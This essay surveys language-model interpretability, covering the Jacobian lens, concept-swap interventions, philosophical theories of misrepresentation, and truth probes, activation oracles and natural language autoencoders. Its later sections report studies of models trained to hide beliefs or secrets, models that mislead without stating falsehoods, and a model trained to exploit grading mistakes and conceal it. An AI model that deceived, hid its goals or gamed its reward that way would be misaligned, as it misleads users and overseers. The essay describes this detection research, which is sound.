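Researchers can learn more by replacing a value than by deleting it. If the network's answer changes to match the new value, general damage is a less plausible explanation. Li and colleagues ran this kind of experiment when they edited the board represented in Othello-GPT.

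### Decoders that use the network's own route to its output

Some decoders take their weights from the network instead of learning them from labels. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the model's last step to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. That step gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit, so the result is a ranked list of tokens. The list is often informative in late layers, since each layer only adds to a running total, but it is less reliable in earlier layers, where the network arranges the same information differently.

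Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this difference with a method called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that records how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. For the toy network it has only two entries:

(slope for a, slope for b) = (3, 0)

A decoder that used these slopes as its weights would read a and ignore b, however well b predicted the truth of the sentence.

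In a real language model, the slopes vary with the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in an activation affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts. This gives one matrix J for each layer, and the lens is

token probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here W contains the model's own weights for scoring tokens, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Replacing J with a matrix that leaves h unchanged gives the logit lens. The top-ranked tokens are those the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write, either immediately or later.

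Averaging separates an activation's general tendency from its effect in one prompt, but it can also hide an effect. If raising a number in the activation made a word more likely in half of the prompts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, the average slope would be zero, and the lens would miss that number even though it affected the word's probability in every prompt.

An older method, the tuned lens, also uses a separate matrix for each layer, but researchers train it to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tended to decode the final answer instead of the intermediate steps they wanted to see.

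### Swapping an unspoken concept

One of their prompts reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is not in the prompt or the answer, but it appears in the Jacobian lens at intermediate layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic.

To test whether the model uses this concept, Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for another. The lens assigns a direction to each token, so they could calculate how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions an activation contained. If the amounts were 5 and 1, for instance, they would change them to 1 and 5 and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. After they did this at every token, the model's most likely answer changed from 8 to 6.

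The new answer is correct for an ant, so this is the kind of change that Harding's criterion of use requires. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 prompts that each required an unspoken intermediate step. The swap put the appropriate new answer first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The directions for "spider" and "8" might overlap, in which case swapping the animals would also swap the answers. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the answers directly and comparing the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it computes the answer.

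Another experiment began with an ordinary kind of probe. For a concept such as China, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations from prompts that implied it and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They then split the resulting direction into two parts. One was the closest match they could make by adding up 25 lens directions, and the other was the remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe's variance. They used each part to swap concepts in 90 prompts:

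| What they swapped | Trials in which the answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two concepts | 60% |
| The lens part of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the lens directions for the concept held fixed | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the concept into the lens directions. When the researchers prevent this, swapping the remainder has little effect. Most of what this probe picks up is therefore more like the toy network's b than its a, though it does have some effect.

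Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether different parts of the model use the same state. They replaced "France" with "China" in that state for prompts about the capital of France, the language most people there speak, and the continent it is on. The same swap made the model answer with China's capital, language and continent. Across sixteen such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength.

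Most of the failed swaps involved concepts that had been only weakly active in the lens beforehand. Swaps of number words also did badly, perhaps because the model does simple arithmetic somewhere the lens doesn't reach, or because the lens has the wrong directions for small numbers. A failed swap is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept.

### Used for one task and not for another

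Whether the model uses a state can also depend on the question. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a language that the text never named, followed by different tasks. In one example the language was Spanish, and the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens for every task. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French":

| Task | Original answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
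| Name a famous author in this language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the first two kinds of task on almost every trial and left the other two largely unaffected. Continuing in Spanish requires some information about the language, but the model seems to get it from another part of its activations. A probe for Spanish could be equally accurate in all four cases, so its accuracy would not reveal the difference between them.

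In a similar experiment, the model continued text with lines of a fixed width and broke the lines at about the right place. No numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties made no difference. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model how long the lines were, it answered 46. This time numbers did appear in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. The lens can therefore miss information that the model is using. Probes can have the opposite problem of finding information that the model doesn't use.

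The lens has other limitations. It has one direction for each token, so it shows a concept like "prompt injection" as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate, some of its lists make no sense to the researchers, and it finds little that is meaningful in the first third of the layers. The percentages come from Anthropic's own researchers and models. *J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, which gives the method some outside support but doesn't confirm the percentages.

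### Can an intervention create a pathway?

An intervention can make a network respond to information that it normally ignores. Suppose that in the toy network, b still tracks the truth of the sentence, but a is 0 for every input. The activation is (0, 1) for true sentences and (0, −1) for false ones. The output is always 0, so the network doesn't use the information about truth.

A researcher now tests the direction (1, 1). She splits each activation into a multiple of this direction and a remainder at right angles to it:

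(0, 1) = 0.5 × (1, 1) + (−0.5, 0.5)

(0, −1) = −0.5 × (1, 1) + (0.5, −0.5)

To make the true sentence look false, she replaces 0.5 with −0.5 in the first line. This gives (−1, 0) and changes the output to −3. The opposite change to the false sentence gives (1, 0) and an output of 3. The outputs change because the direction combines b, which carries information about whether the sentence is true but has no effect on the output, with a, which affects the output but normally carries no such information. The intervention connects the two, which makes it look as if the network uses this direction to decide whether a sentence is true, even though it normally doesn't.

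Makelov and colleagues described this problem in 2023 and called it an "interpretability illusion". The researcher could detect it here by swapping a and b separately between the two activations, since neither swap would change the output.

In their 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues objected that explanations most researchers would accept can also count as illusions under this definition. Testing the parts separately can indeed be misleading. Suppose that a different network computes

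output = max(0, a + b − 1)

and that the activation is (0, 0) for false sentences and (1, 1) for true ones. Changing either number from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0, but changing both raises it to 1. This network really does use the two numbers together.

The swaps with the Jacobian lens are less open to the objection because Gurnee and colleagues calculated the lens directions in advance from general text, rather than choosing them to make a particular swap succeed. An accidental push towards the answer "6" also wouldn't explain why one swap can produce the right capital, language and continent, or why swaps tend to fail when the original concept is weakly active. But a lens direction is by definition one that affects the output, so some of the effect could still be artificial, particularly in the trials with doubled strength.

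Harding describes a related problem. An intervention can push an activation far from its usual values and cause strange behaviour that gets worse from layer to layer. One precaution is to replace the whole activation with one from another real input. This keeps the values realistic, but the two inputs must differ only in the property under study, and such pairs are hard to find outside simple test sentences. The researcher must also assume that the network represented the second input correctly.

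Interventions can also fail to detect use. Suppose a network outputs 3 times the larger of a and b, and both are 1. Setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 3 because the other is still 1. Setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0, which shows that the output depends on them.

### Is a consumer an interpreter?

A successful intervention can identify a consumer, such as the multiplication by 3 in the toy network. If "interpreter" just means a consumer, networks contain many interpreters, and no regress follows. If it means something that understands what it reads, these experiments haven't found one, and they don't depend on one existing.

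Harding does describe the later layers as interpreting an activation. By her definition, they interpret it as meaning that a word is a noun if every suitable probe would predict "noun" from it. She adds that they never do this explicitly. An interpretation in her sense is a summary of what a set of probes would output, and the researcher supplied the label "noun".

The Jacobian lens relies less on the researcher's labels, since its words come from the model's vocabulary and its weights from the model's tendency to write them. A reader still has to know what "spider" means to interpret the lens, but the model answers 6 after the swap whether or not anyone looks at it.

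Gurnee and colleagues compare the states they found to a global workspace. Some neuroscientists think such a workspace makes information available to many separate processes in the brain, and that this explains which information is conscious. The experiments only require that several parts of the model respond to the same state, for example one that supplies capitals and another that supplies languages. None of these parts has to survey the whole workspace, though the name could suggest an inner audience that does. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

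Finding a consumer also doesn't settle what a state represents. Baker and colleagues point to the optic tectum, a region of the frog's brain that responds to small moving dark spots and controls how the frog catches prey. Scientists have known this for decades and still disagree about what the region represents. The spider experiment alone has the same weakness, because a consumer that supplies the number of legs could respond in the same way to "spider" and to "animal with eight legs". Testing more consumers narrows the possibilities. If the state for France represented only "country in Europe", that would explain the continent the model gives, but not the capital or the language. Swapping activations inside the model still can't rule out that the state concerns only the word "France" and the words that usually accompany it.

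## What makes a representation wrong, and does that require an interpreter?

Suppose that an image-recognition network has a direction in its activations that usually becomes active when a picture shows a horse. The same direction then becomes active for a dim picture of a cow in a field at night. This is a mistake only if the activation means "horse" rather than "horse or cow at night", which would correctly describe the picture.

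### The disjunction problem

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement that joins alternatives with "or". Landau and Keren trace it to a 1987 book by Jerry Fodor, who argued that a state's causes are not enough to determine its content. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, argues that interpretability researchers face the same problem.

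Imagine 100 pictures, of which 50 show horses, 10 show cows at night and 40 show other animals in daylight. The direction is active for the first 60 and inactive for the rest. Two possible labels fit it as follows:

| Label | Accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 90% | 0.61 bits |
| Horse or cow at night | 100% | 0.97 bits |

The disjunctive label fits better, and a researcher can always improve the fit by adding to the label whatever else activates the direction. If the best-fitting label were the content, no state could be wrong.

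One reader of the dialogue suggested that the researcher had chosen a poor label, and that "looks like a horse" would cover the cow too. This also removes the error, but only by making the state about appearances instead of animals. We can't use correlation to tell whether the state is about horses or their appearance either, since light reflected from a horse reaches the camera whenever the horse is in view.

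A probe's labels determine whether its output is wrong by the researcher's standard. If she wants to find horses, she labels the cow picture 0, and a high output is an error. A colleague who wants to warn drivers about large animals on a dark road might label it 1, and then the same output is correct. The dialogue compares this to a false sentence in Wikipedia, which is wrong only because of how readers understand it. Philosophers wanted to explain how a state could be wrong by its own standard, without a further interpreter.

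A more ordinary possibility is that the researcher has found the wrong direction. A method for finding directions may return a mixture of the network's horse state and something else, and the mixture may respond to the cow even though the horse state doesn't. In that case the researcher would have measured the wrong thing, and the network wouldn't have misrepresented anything.

Harding's third criterion requires only that a state could misrepresent something. It doesn't specify what would make the state wrong, and philosophers have proposed several answers.

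### What training selected the state to do

Function-based (teleosemantic) theories start from the fact that things with a function can malfunction. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Ruth Millikan argues that only pumping is its function, because pumping helped ancestral animals survive and so explains why animals still have hearts. A heart that stops still has this function. Similarly, a state with the function of representing horses can fail to do so, as when a cow activates it. In Fred Dretske's related theory, a state represents what it has the function of indicating.

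In a neural network, training can play the role of evolution. Suppose the network learned from captioned pictures, including some of cows at night with the caption "cow". Activating the horse direction for those pictures increased the penalty, so training tended to reduce that activation. If a cow still activates the direction, that is a failure, so the state means "horse" and is wrong.

The case is harder if the training pictures included no cows at night. As another reader of the dialogue pointed out, training then did not select against responding to them. A "horse" detector and a "horse or cow at night" detector would have received the same penalty on every training picture.

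A defender of Millikan could reply that the direction survived training because it responded to horses. Responding to cows at night contributed nothing to its success, just as the thumping noise contributes nothing to the heart's. This is a good reason to leave "or cow at night" out of the content. But if every horse in the training pictures had a certain outline, "animal with a horse-like outline" explains the direction's success as well as "horse" does, and the cow in the dark may have had that outline too.

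The same reader proposed looking at future selection instead. If a person is told "That was a cow; you can tell from the horns", and the brain region then stops responding to cows at night, its earlier response counts as a malfunction. This proposal works better for people than for a network whose weights stay fixed after training.

It is also unclear which parts of a network have functions. Training rewards the output of the whole network, and a network could recognize animals perfectly with components that respond to "horse or night cow or submarine", as long as later layers combined enough of them in the right way. If a cow activated the horse direction, later layers might also correct the error so that the network still output "cow". Landau and Keren therefore stress that a state's function depends on what uses it as well as on what causes it.

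Function-based theories don't require an interpreter. People may have supplied the standard of correctness by writing the captions, but the state can be wrong even if nobody reads it afterwards. A researcher who accepts such a theory has to study the training process, because a probe applied to the finished network shows only what the state responds to now.

### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person. This "Swampman" would behave exactly like the original, but would have no evolutionary history and would never have learned anything. If content depends on history, his thoughts have no content, so he can't mistake a cow for a horse. Many people find this hard to accept, because he could try to saddle a cow just as someone who had made that mistake would.

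A neural network would have its own Swampman if a faulty program filled a file with random numbers that happened to match the trained network's weights. Every probe would perform equally well on the two networks, and every intervention would have the same effect. If Millikan is right, only the trained network misrepresents the cow, so no experiment on activations alone can detect the difference.

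Nicholas Shea accepts part of this conclusion. According to Landau and Keren, he holds that a new Swampman has no settled content but can acquire it by interacting with the world, learning from feedback and developing stable patterns of success and failure. Functions can come from learning and design as well as biological evolution, which makes the theory easier to apply to language models, since they didn't evolve. The accidental network, however, would need some equivalent of feedback. If its weights never changed and nobody kept it because it worked, it is not obvious how its states would acquire functions.

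### Mistaken expectations

Another reader of the LessWrong dialogue rejected the appeal to functions and proposed a test that uses only the expectations a state causes. Suppose someone is about to shine a torch on the animal. If the observer confidently expects to see a horse and then sees a cow, the observer was wrong. If the observer expects brown fur or black-and-white spots with equal probability, "horse or cow at night" may accurately describe what the state means.

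Suppose that a video network predicts the next frame, and that half of the dim animals that activate its horse direction turn out to be cows. For simplicity, let all the horses be brown and all the cows spotted. If the network gives brown fur a probability of 0.95, its average penalty is

½ × −log₂(0.95) + ½ × −log₂(0.05) ≈ 2.2 bits

A network that gave each coat a probability of 0.5 would have a penalty of only 1 bit. The average matters because a single surprising outcome is weak evidence that a probability was wrong. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 5% may be right even if it rains.

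To apply this test, a researcher has to find out which expectations the state causes, for example by changing the horse direction and checking whether the predicted coat changes. Swampman is no problem for this account, because he has expectations as soon as he exists. The account also removes part of the original question. Its proponent thinks that once we know everything a state leads the network to expect, there is nothing more to discover about whether the state "really" means "horse".

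A critic could object that an expectation is itself a representation, so something must make the expectation of brown fur about fur. The video network's prediction is a list of pixel values, which a program can compare with the next frame without understanding either. This answers the objection only in part, because the comparison determines the content only as far as that content makes a difference to pixels.

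The limitation is more serious for language models because they learn to predict text. If a model is continuing an article by someone who thinks the Earth is flat, "flat" may be an excellent prediction but a false statement. Steve, a speaker in the dialogue, says that by its own standard such a model is not misrepresenting anything. Goldstein and Levinstein reject the more general argument that models trained to predict the next word cannot represent the world. Even if they are right, predictive success and truth are different standards, and a theory of content for language models has to explain which one applies to a given state.

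### The best interpretation of the whole system

Interpretivism begins with the whole system and its behaviour. Davidson's 1973 project of "radical interpretation" was to work out what a person believes, wants and means from behavioural facts alone. An interpreter does this partly by assuming that most of the person's beliefs are true and consistent with each other. In a 1974 reply, David Lewis allowed the interpreter to use all the physical facts about the person, including facts about the brain.

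Suppose our network controls a farm robot that takes carrots to horses and hay to cows. One night it takes a carrot to a cow, but when the lights come on it goes back for hay. On one interpretation, the robot's goal is to give each animal its usual food, and it briefly mistook the cow for a horse. On a second, it correctly represented the animal as a "horse or cow at night" and has the odd goal of giving carrots to horses and unlit cows. If the robot also brushes horses and leads them to a different stable, the second interpretation needs the same exception in every goal. The first is simpler and explains why the robot went back for hay, so an interpretivist has good reason to say that the robot was wrong.

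This seems to require an interpreter again. If content depends on interpretation, does the robot's state mean anything when nobody is there to interpret it?

If content required an actual interpreter, the robot would make its mistake only once someone had described it, and two people with different descriptions could give the same state different contents. The interpreter's own thoughts would need interpreting too, which starts the regress.

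Davidson and Dennett are better understood as requiring only a possible interpreter. Davidson wrote that what a fully informed interpreter *could* learn about a speaker's meaning is all there is to learn. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argues that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, even if nobody has thought of that description. A noisy picture of stripes contains a pattern because "stripes, with these exceptions" is shorter than a list of every dot. For Dennett, beliefs are patterns of this kind in behaviour. The pattern in the robot's behaviour exists whether or not anyone notices it.

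A merely possible interpreter has no thoughts that need interpreting, so the regress doesn't begin. But the theory still needs a standard for which interpretation is best, and simplicity may not always favor a single one. Dennett accepts that two interpretations may work equally well, with no further fact to decide between them. If the robot never corrected itself and did nothing else with horses, there might be no definite answer about whether it was wrong.

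Interpretivism is also less helpful for individual activations. It assigns content to the beliefs of the robot as a whole, and a belief might not correspond to any single direction a probe could find.

### Probes for truth

Truth probes face the same problem, with "true" in place of "horse". In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two early methods, one from Azaria and Mitchell's "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" and one from Burns and colleagues. Both failed to generalize in basic ways. For example, a classifier trained on affirmative statements failed on statements containing "not".

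A toy network can show how this might happen. Bürger and colleagues later proposed that language models have one general truth direction and another whose relation to truth changes when a statement is negated. Suppose an activation has one number for each direction. The first is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is 2 if the statement would be true without "not", and −2 if it would be false. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns weights proportional to (1, 2), because both numbers separate true from false in those statements and the second varies more.

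| Statement | Activation | Score | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 5 | True |
| Paris is in Spain | (−1, −2) | −5 | False |
| Paris is not in Spain | (1, −2) | −3 | False |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 3 | True |

The probe gets both negated statements wrong, although the first number in the activation correctly indicates whether they are true. If the researcher trains the probe on both kinds of statement, the second number stops being useful and the probe relies on the first.

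Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that even if language models have beliefs, the methods were unlikely to find them. According to Williams and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann hold that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it to produce suitable behaviour. Marks and Tegmark responded with new datasets and interventions that changed how a model treated statements. In a later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four criteria for belief: the states should be accurate, cohere with one another, work across different subjects and guide what the system does. A state can meet these criteria to different degrees, so describing it as "belief-like" may be more useful than simply saying whether it is a belief.

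Better datasets don't rule out every alternative label for what a probe has found. Friedman and Duede (2026) point out in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that a probe for "true" may have found "widely believed by experts", since the two labels agree on almost every sentence a researcher would use. To separate them, she needs sentences that the experts are wrong about. She usually can't supply those for current science, because she relies on experts to tell her which sentences are true.

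### Whose beliefs count when a model plays a role?

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a dataset in which a reply is a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. By that definition, a model told to play a flat-earther does not lie when it denies that the Earth is round, because it was not told to deceive anyone. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) do count this as a lie. They compare each reply with the model's "default belief", meaning what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They chose this standard because a falsehood can harm a user whatever the model's internal reason for producing it.

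Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 replies from three models playing 15 characters, such as a medieval physician and a conspiracy theorist, or answering as an ordinary assistant. At first, the true replies all followed the assistant prompt and the false ones all followed a character prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore placed the true and false replies after the same character prompt.

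They also tested whether probes confuse truth with obeying instructions. The model had to answer a sum in square brackets, and the probe saw the right answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", and a wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]". These are some of the AUROC scores for Llama 3.3 70B, where 0.5 is chance and 0 means that the probe ranks every false answer above every true one:

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Brackets test |
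|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The new probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first four probes all did well when the prompts differed, but in most cases they ranked the obedient wrong answer above the disobedient right one. The new probe's training data included prompts that told the model to answer incorrectly, so the obedient answer to those prompts was false. Its perfect score on the brackets test is therefore unsurprising. Its result with the character prompts is better evidence because it had not been trained on them.

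A low score here could come from a state that accurately represents what the flat-earther would say, so it doesn't show that the model has misrepresented anything. The dataset also can't separate truth from default belief, because von Klinski and colleagues discarded questions on which the assistant's usual answer was false. They expect other confounding factors to remain. On a different model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three of their tests for such factors but scored only 0.171 with the character prompts.

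In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tried to check models' beliefs independently, using 13 models trained to hide what they believe. The evidence for the hidden beliefs came from the models' written reasoning and their behaviour on new tasks. Both activation probes did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. A language model that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

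Even a perfect truth probe would not detect every deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models could reliably mislead people without saying anything false.

### Can researchers log a model's thoughts?

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers has the more ambitious aim of identifying a system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. Detecting the concepts "kill" and "humans" doesn't show whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Identifying the whole proposition isn't enough either, because it matters whether the system predicts an earthquake or has one as a goal.

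Chalmers therefore proposes "thought logging", which would record a system's most important attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, then an 80% credence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. To avoid arguments about whether machines have minds, he allows "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat can have. Existing methods do only parts of what thought logging requires. To decode claims such as "Greg lives in Italy", for example, Feng and colleagues trained one probe for names, one for countries and a third to detect which name goes with which country. Probes need examples whose truth the researcher already knows, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probes to goals.

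The best objection to thought logging is that the program would have to solve the disjunction problem before it could write an entry. For example, it would have to determine whether to record "there is a horse" or "there is a horse or a cow at night." On a function-based theory, the correct entries could differ for two systems with identical activations but different histories.

Chalmers has a partial answer. The facts he would give the program include the network's training history and, where necessary, its environment. He also notes that theories of content increasingly consider both the information a state carries and how the system uses it. In our example, the correlations support the disjunction, but if later layers respond to the cow exactly as they do to horses, that is a reason to write "horse". He admits that nobody has a complete theory of content, but thinks partial theories, limited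 to certain systems or attitudes, may be enough to make progress.

### Does behaviour have to come first?

Friedman and Duede doubt that internal methods can identify beliefs without much more evidence from behaviour. They use Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A defence lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent without believing it. Belief and acceptance can both guide action, and both have to be fairly coherent, so a probe might respond to either. They change differently, because acceptance depends on the practical stakes, while belief should depend on evidence.

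Researchers should therefore vary the conversation, the tools a model can use and the consequences of its answers, and observe what it does. In a comparison Friedman and Duede borrow from neuroscience, a person would be unlikely to discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather, but would know what to look for in a feather after watching birds fly. One of Friedman and Duede's examples is a study in which Geng and colleagues asked language models about subjects such as single-use plastics and gave them a related choice, such as which cutlery to use. After the models debated the subject or read about it, both their stated beliefs and their choices changed.

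This is an argument about evidence, so someone can accept it without accepting interpretivism. A heart's function may depend on evolution even if doctors discover that function by watching hearts beat.

Williams and colleagues give the best reply. They agree that researchers have neglected behaviour but deny that studying it competes with studying mechanisms. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. For example, a behavioural test that never includes a sleeper agent's trigger will not distinguish the agent from a harmless model, whatever else the researcher varies. Friedman and Duede accept that internal methods can produce important results, and their distinction suggests a way to improve those methods. A researcher could record activations while changing the stakes and keeping the evidence fixed, then while changing the evidence and keeping the stakes fixed. If a probe's output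 changed only with the evidence, she would have some reason to call the state a belief.

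## What changes when the decoder is a language model?

An ordinary probe outputs a number whose meaning a researcher chose in advance. Some newer decoders output English text instead, which can include things the researcher hadn't thought of. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used one to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had answered an English message in Russian. The decoder's text suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which no probe had been trained to detect.

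This kind of decoder is a language model that contains a lot of information about Russian speakers. It may use that information to infer something plausible, much as Goedecke's mind-reader supplied his own knowledge of German. Researchers who rely on these decoders therefore have a practical reason to ask how much of the interpretation comes from the decoder.

### Finding directions first and naming them later

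Researchers already had a way to find unexpected concepts in activations, the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input from an internal code. A sparse autoencoder represents an activation h as a sum of directions from a long list, using as few of them as it can:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction and each f is the amount of that direction in this activation. Training reduces the gap between the sum and h, and penalises having many amounts above zero. Suppose the directions include (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The autoencoder could use 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, or 5 of the third. The penalty favours using the third because only one amount is then above zero.

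Training uses no labels, and Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, stress that it doesn't reward readable directions either. A person or a language model has to name each direction afterwards by looking at the inputs on which it is most active and describing what they have in common. If the inputs are "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the label might be "city names".

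Bills and colleagues automated this labeling step in 2023 for single neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. They scored each label by how well it predicted the neuron's activity on other text. A label can pass this test by describing something that only correlates with the real cause. For example, "horse" might pass for a direction that also responds to cows at night. But a researcher who doubts a label can replace it without changing the direction, because the label isn't used in the reconstruction.

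### Training a model to answer questions about activations

The earliest verbal decoders needed no training. In Patchscopes, researchers insert an activation into a language model as it processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and let the model finish the sentence. Barez and colleagues explain that this gives the model a kind of input it was not trained on. LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses this by training the decoder on activations.

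Each training example consists of some activations, a question and an answer. In one example, a user asks the target model, the model under study, to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics, then asks whether it would like to discuss any thought-provoking idea. The decoder is given activations from the conversation and asked how the assistant engages the user. It is trained to answer that the assistant presents paradoxes about quantum mechanics. According to Barez and colleagues, another language model wrote the instructions, questions and answers. The "correct" answer is therefore an inference from the instructions, and nobody has checked separately that the activations contain it.

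Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, compared LatentQA's training method with Patchscopes on factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. With the language model Llama 3.1 8B, LatentQA's method averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended LatentQA to a wider range of questions. An activation oracle receives a layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question. At an early layer of the oracle, each activation v from the target model is added to the oracle's own activation h for one placeholder:

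new h = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Dividing v by its length and multiplying by the length of h makes it as long as h. If h has length 10 and v has length 50, v shrinks to a fifth of its length. The oracle therefore receives the direction of the activation but not its original length.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were questions about a model's instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about texts, and some asked the oracle to predict the words just before or after the activation's position in a text. The last kind needs no human labels. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took ten hours on one high-end GPU.

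Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In the Taboo test, each of twenty models gave hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. On a test with instructions hidden in code, the oracle scored 59% and the earlier method 52%, though someone without access to the model's internals could do better by prompting it to reveal the secret. On a test of detecting harmful training, the oracle did about as well as an existing method. It matched or beat the best alternative on three of the four tests in the study.

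An auditor looking for an unknown secret word can't easily train a linear probe, which needs labelled examples, but can question an oracle without them. However, the oracle isn't trained to express uncertainty, and Karvonen and colleagues report that it often guesses wrong. It could also be right for the wrong reason. In an example from Anthropic's summary of this work, a model might encode several facts about a user without inferring that the user is Irish, and an oracle could combine those facts and answer "Irish".

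### Natural language autoencoders

A question can suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle may say yes because it sounds plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this with a decoder that gets no question about the subject. Their natural language autoencoder, or NLA, works like an ordinary autoencoder, except that its internal code is a piece of English text:

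1. The verbalizer, a modified copy of the target model, receives one activation h where the representation of a word would normally go. It writes a short explanation z.
2. The reconstructor, another copy that stops at the layer h came from, reads z and produces a list of numbers ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary fitting, with h as the correct answer. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes explanations more likely if they lead to a better reconstruction. The standard score is the fraction of variance explained:

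FVE = 1 − (average ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If the average squared error is 0.25 and the average squared distance from h̄ is 1, the FVE is 0.75. Always guessing h̄ would give an FVE of 0.

This objective doesn't require readable English. The two copies could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score kept rising. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was instructed to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. A penalty also discouraged the verbalizer from drifting far from this style. The English is readable partly because it follows another model's guess at how such a description should sound.

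The first stage produced an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and further training raised it to 0.6–0.8. The explanations also became more informative on five tests with known answers, but some gains were small. On a classification test, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so they are useful only for comparing NLAs with each other.

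Linear probes may still be better at simple classification. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results from a similar decoder that Chalnev developed independently. The decoder's explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations more accurately.

NLAs did better in an audit of a model that Anthropic had trained to behave badly. The model had learned from documents about a fictional Oxford study of mistakes in the system that grades a model's answers during training. It then learned to exploit these mistakes, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an automated auditor with an NLA, but without access to the training data, found the underlying motive in 12–15% of attempts. Without an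 NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

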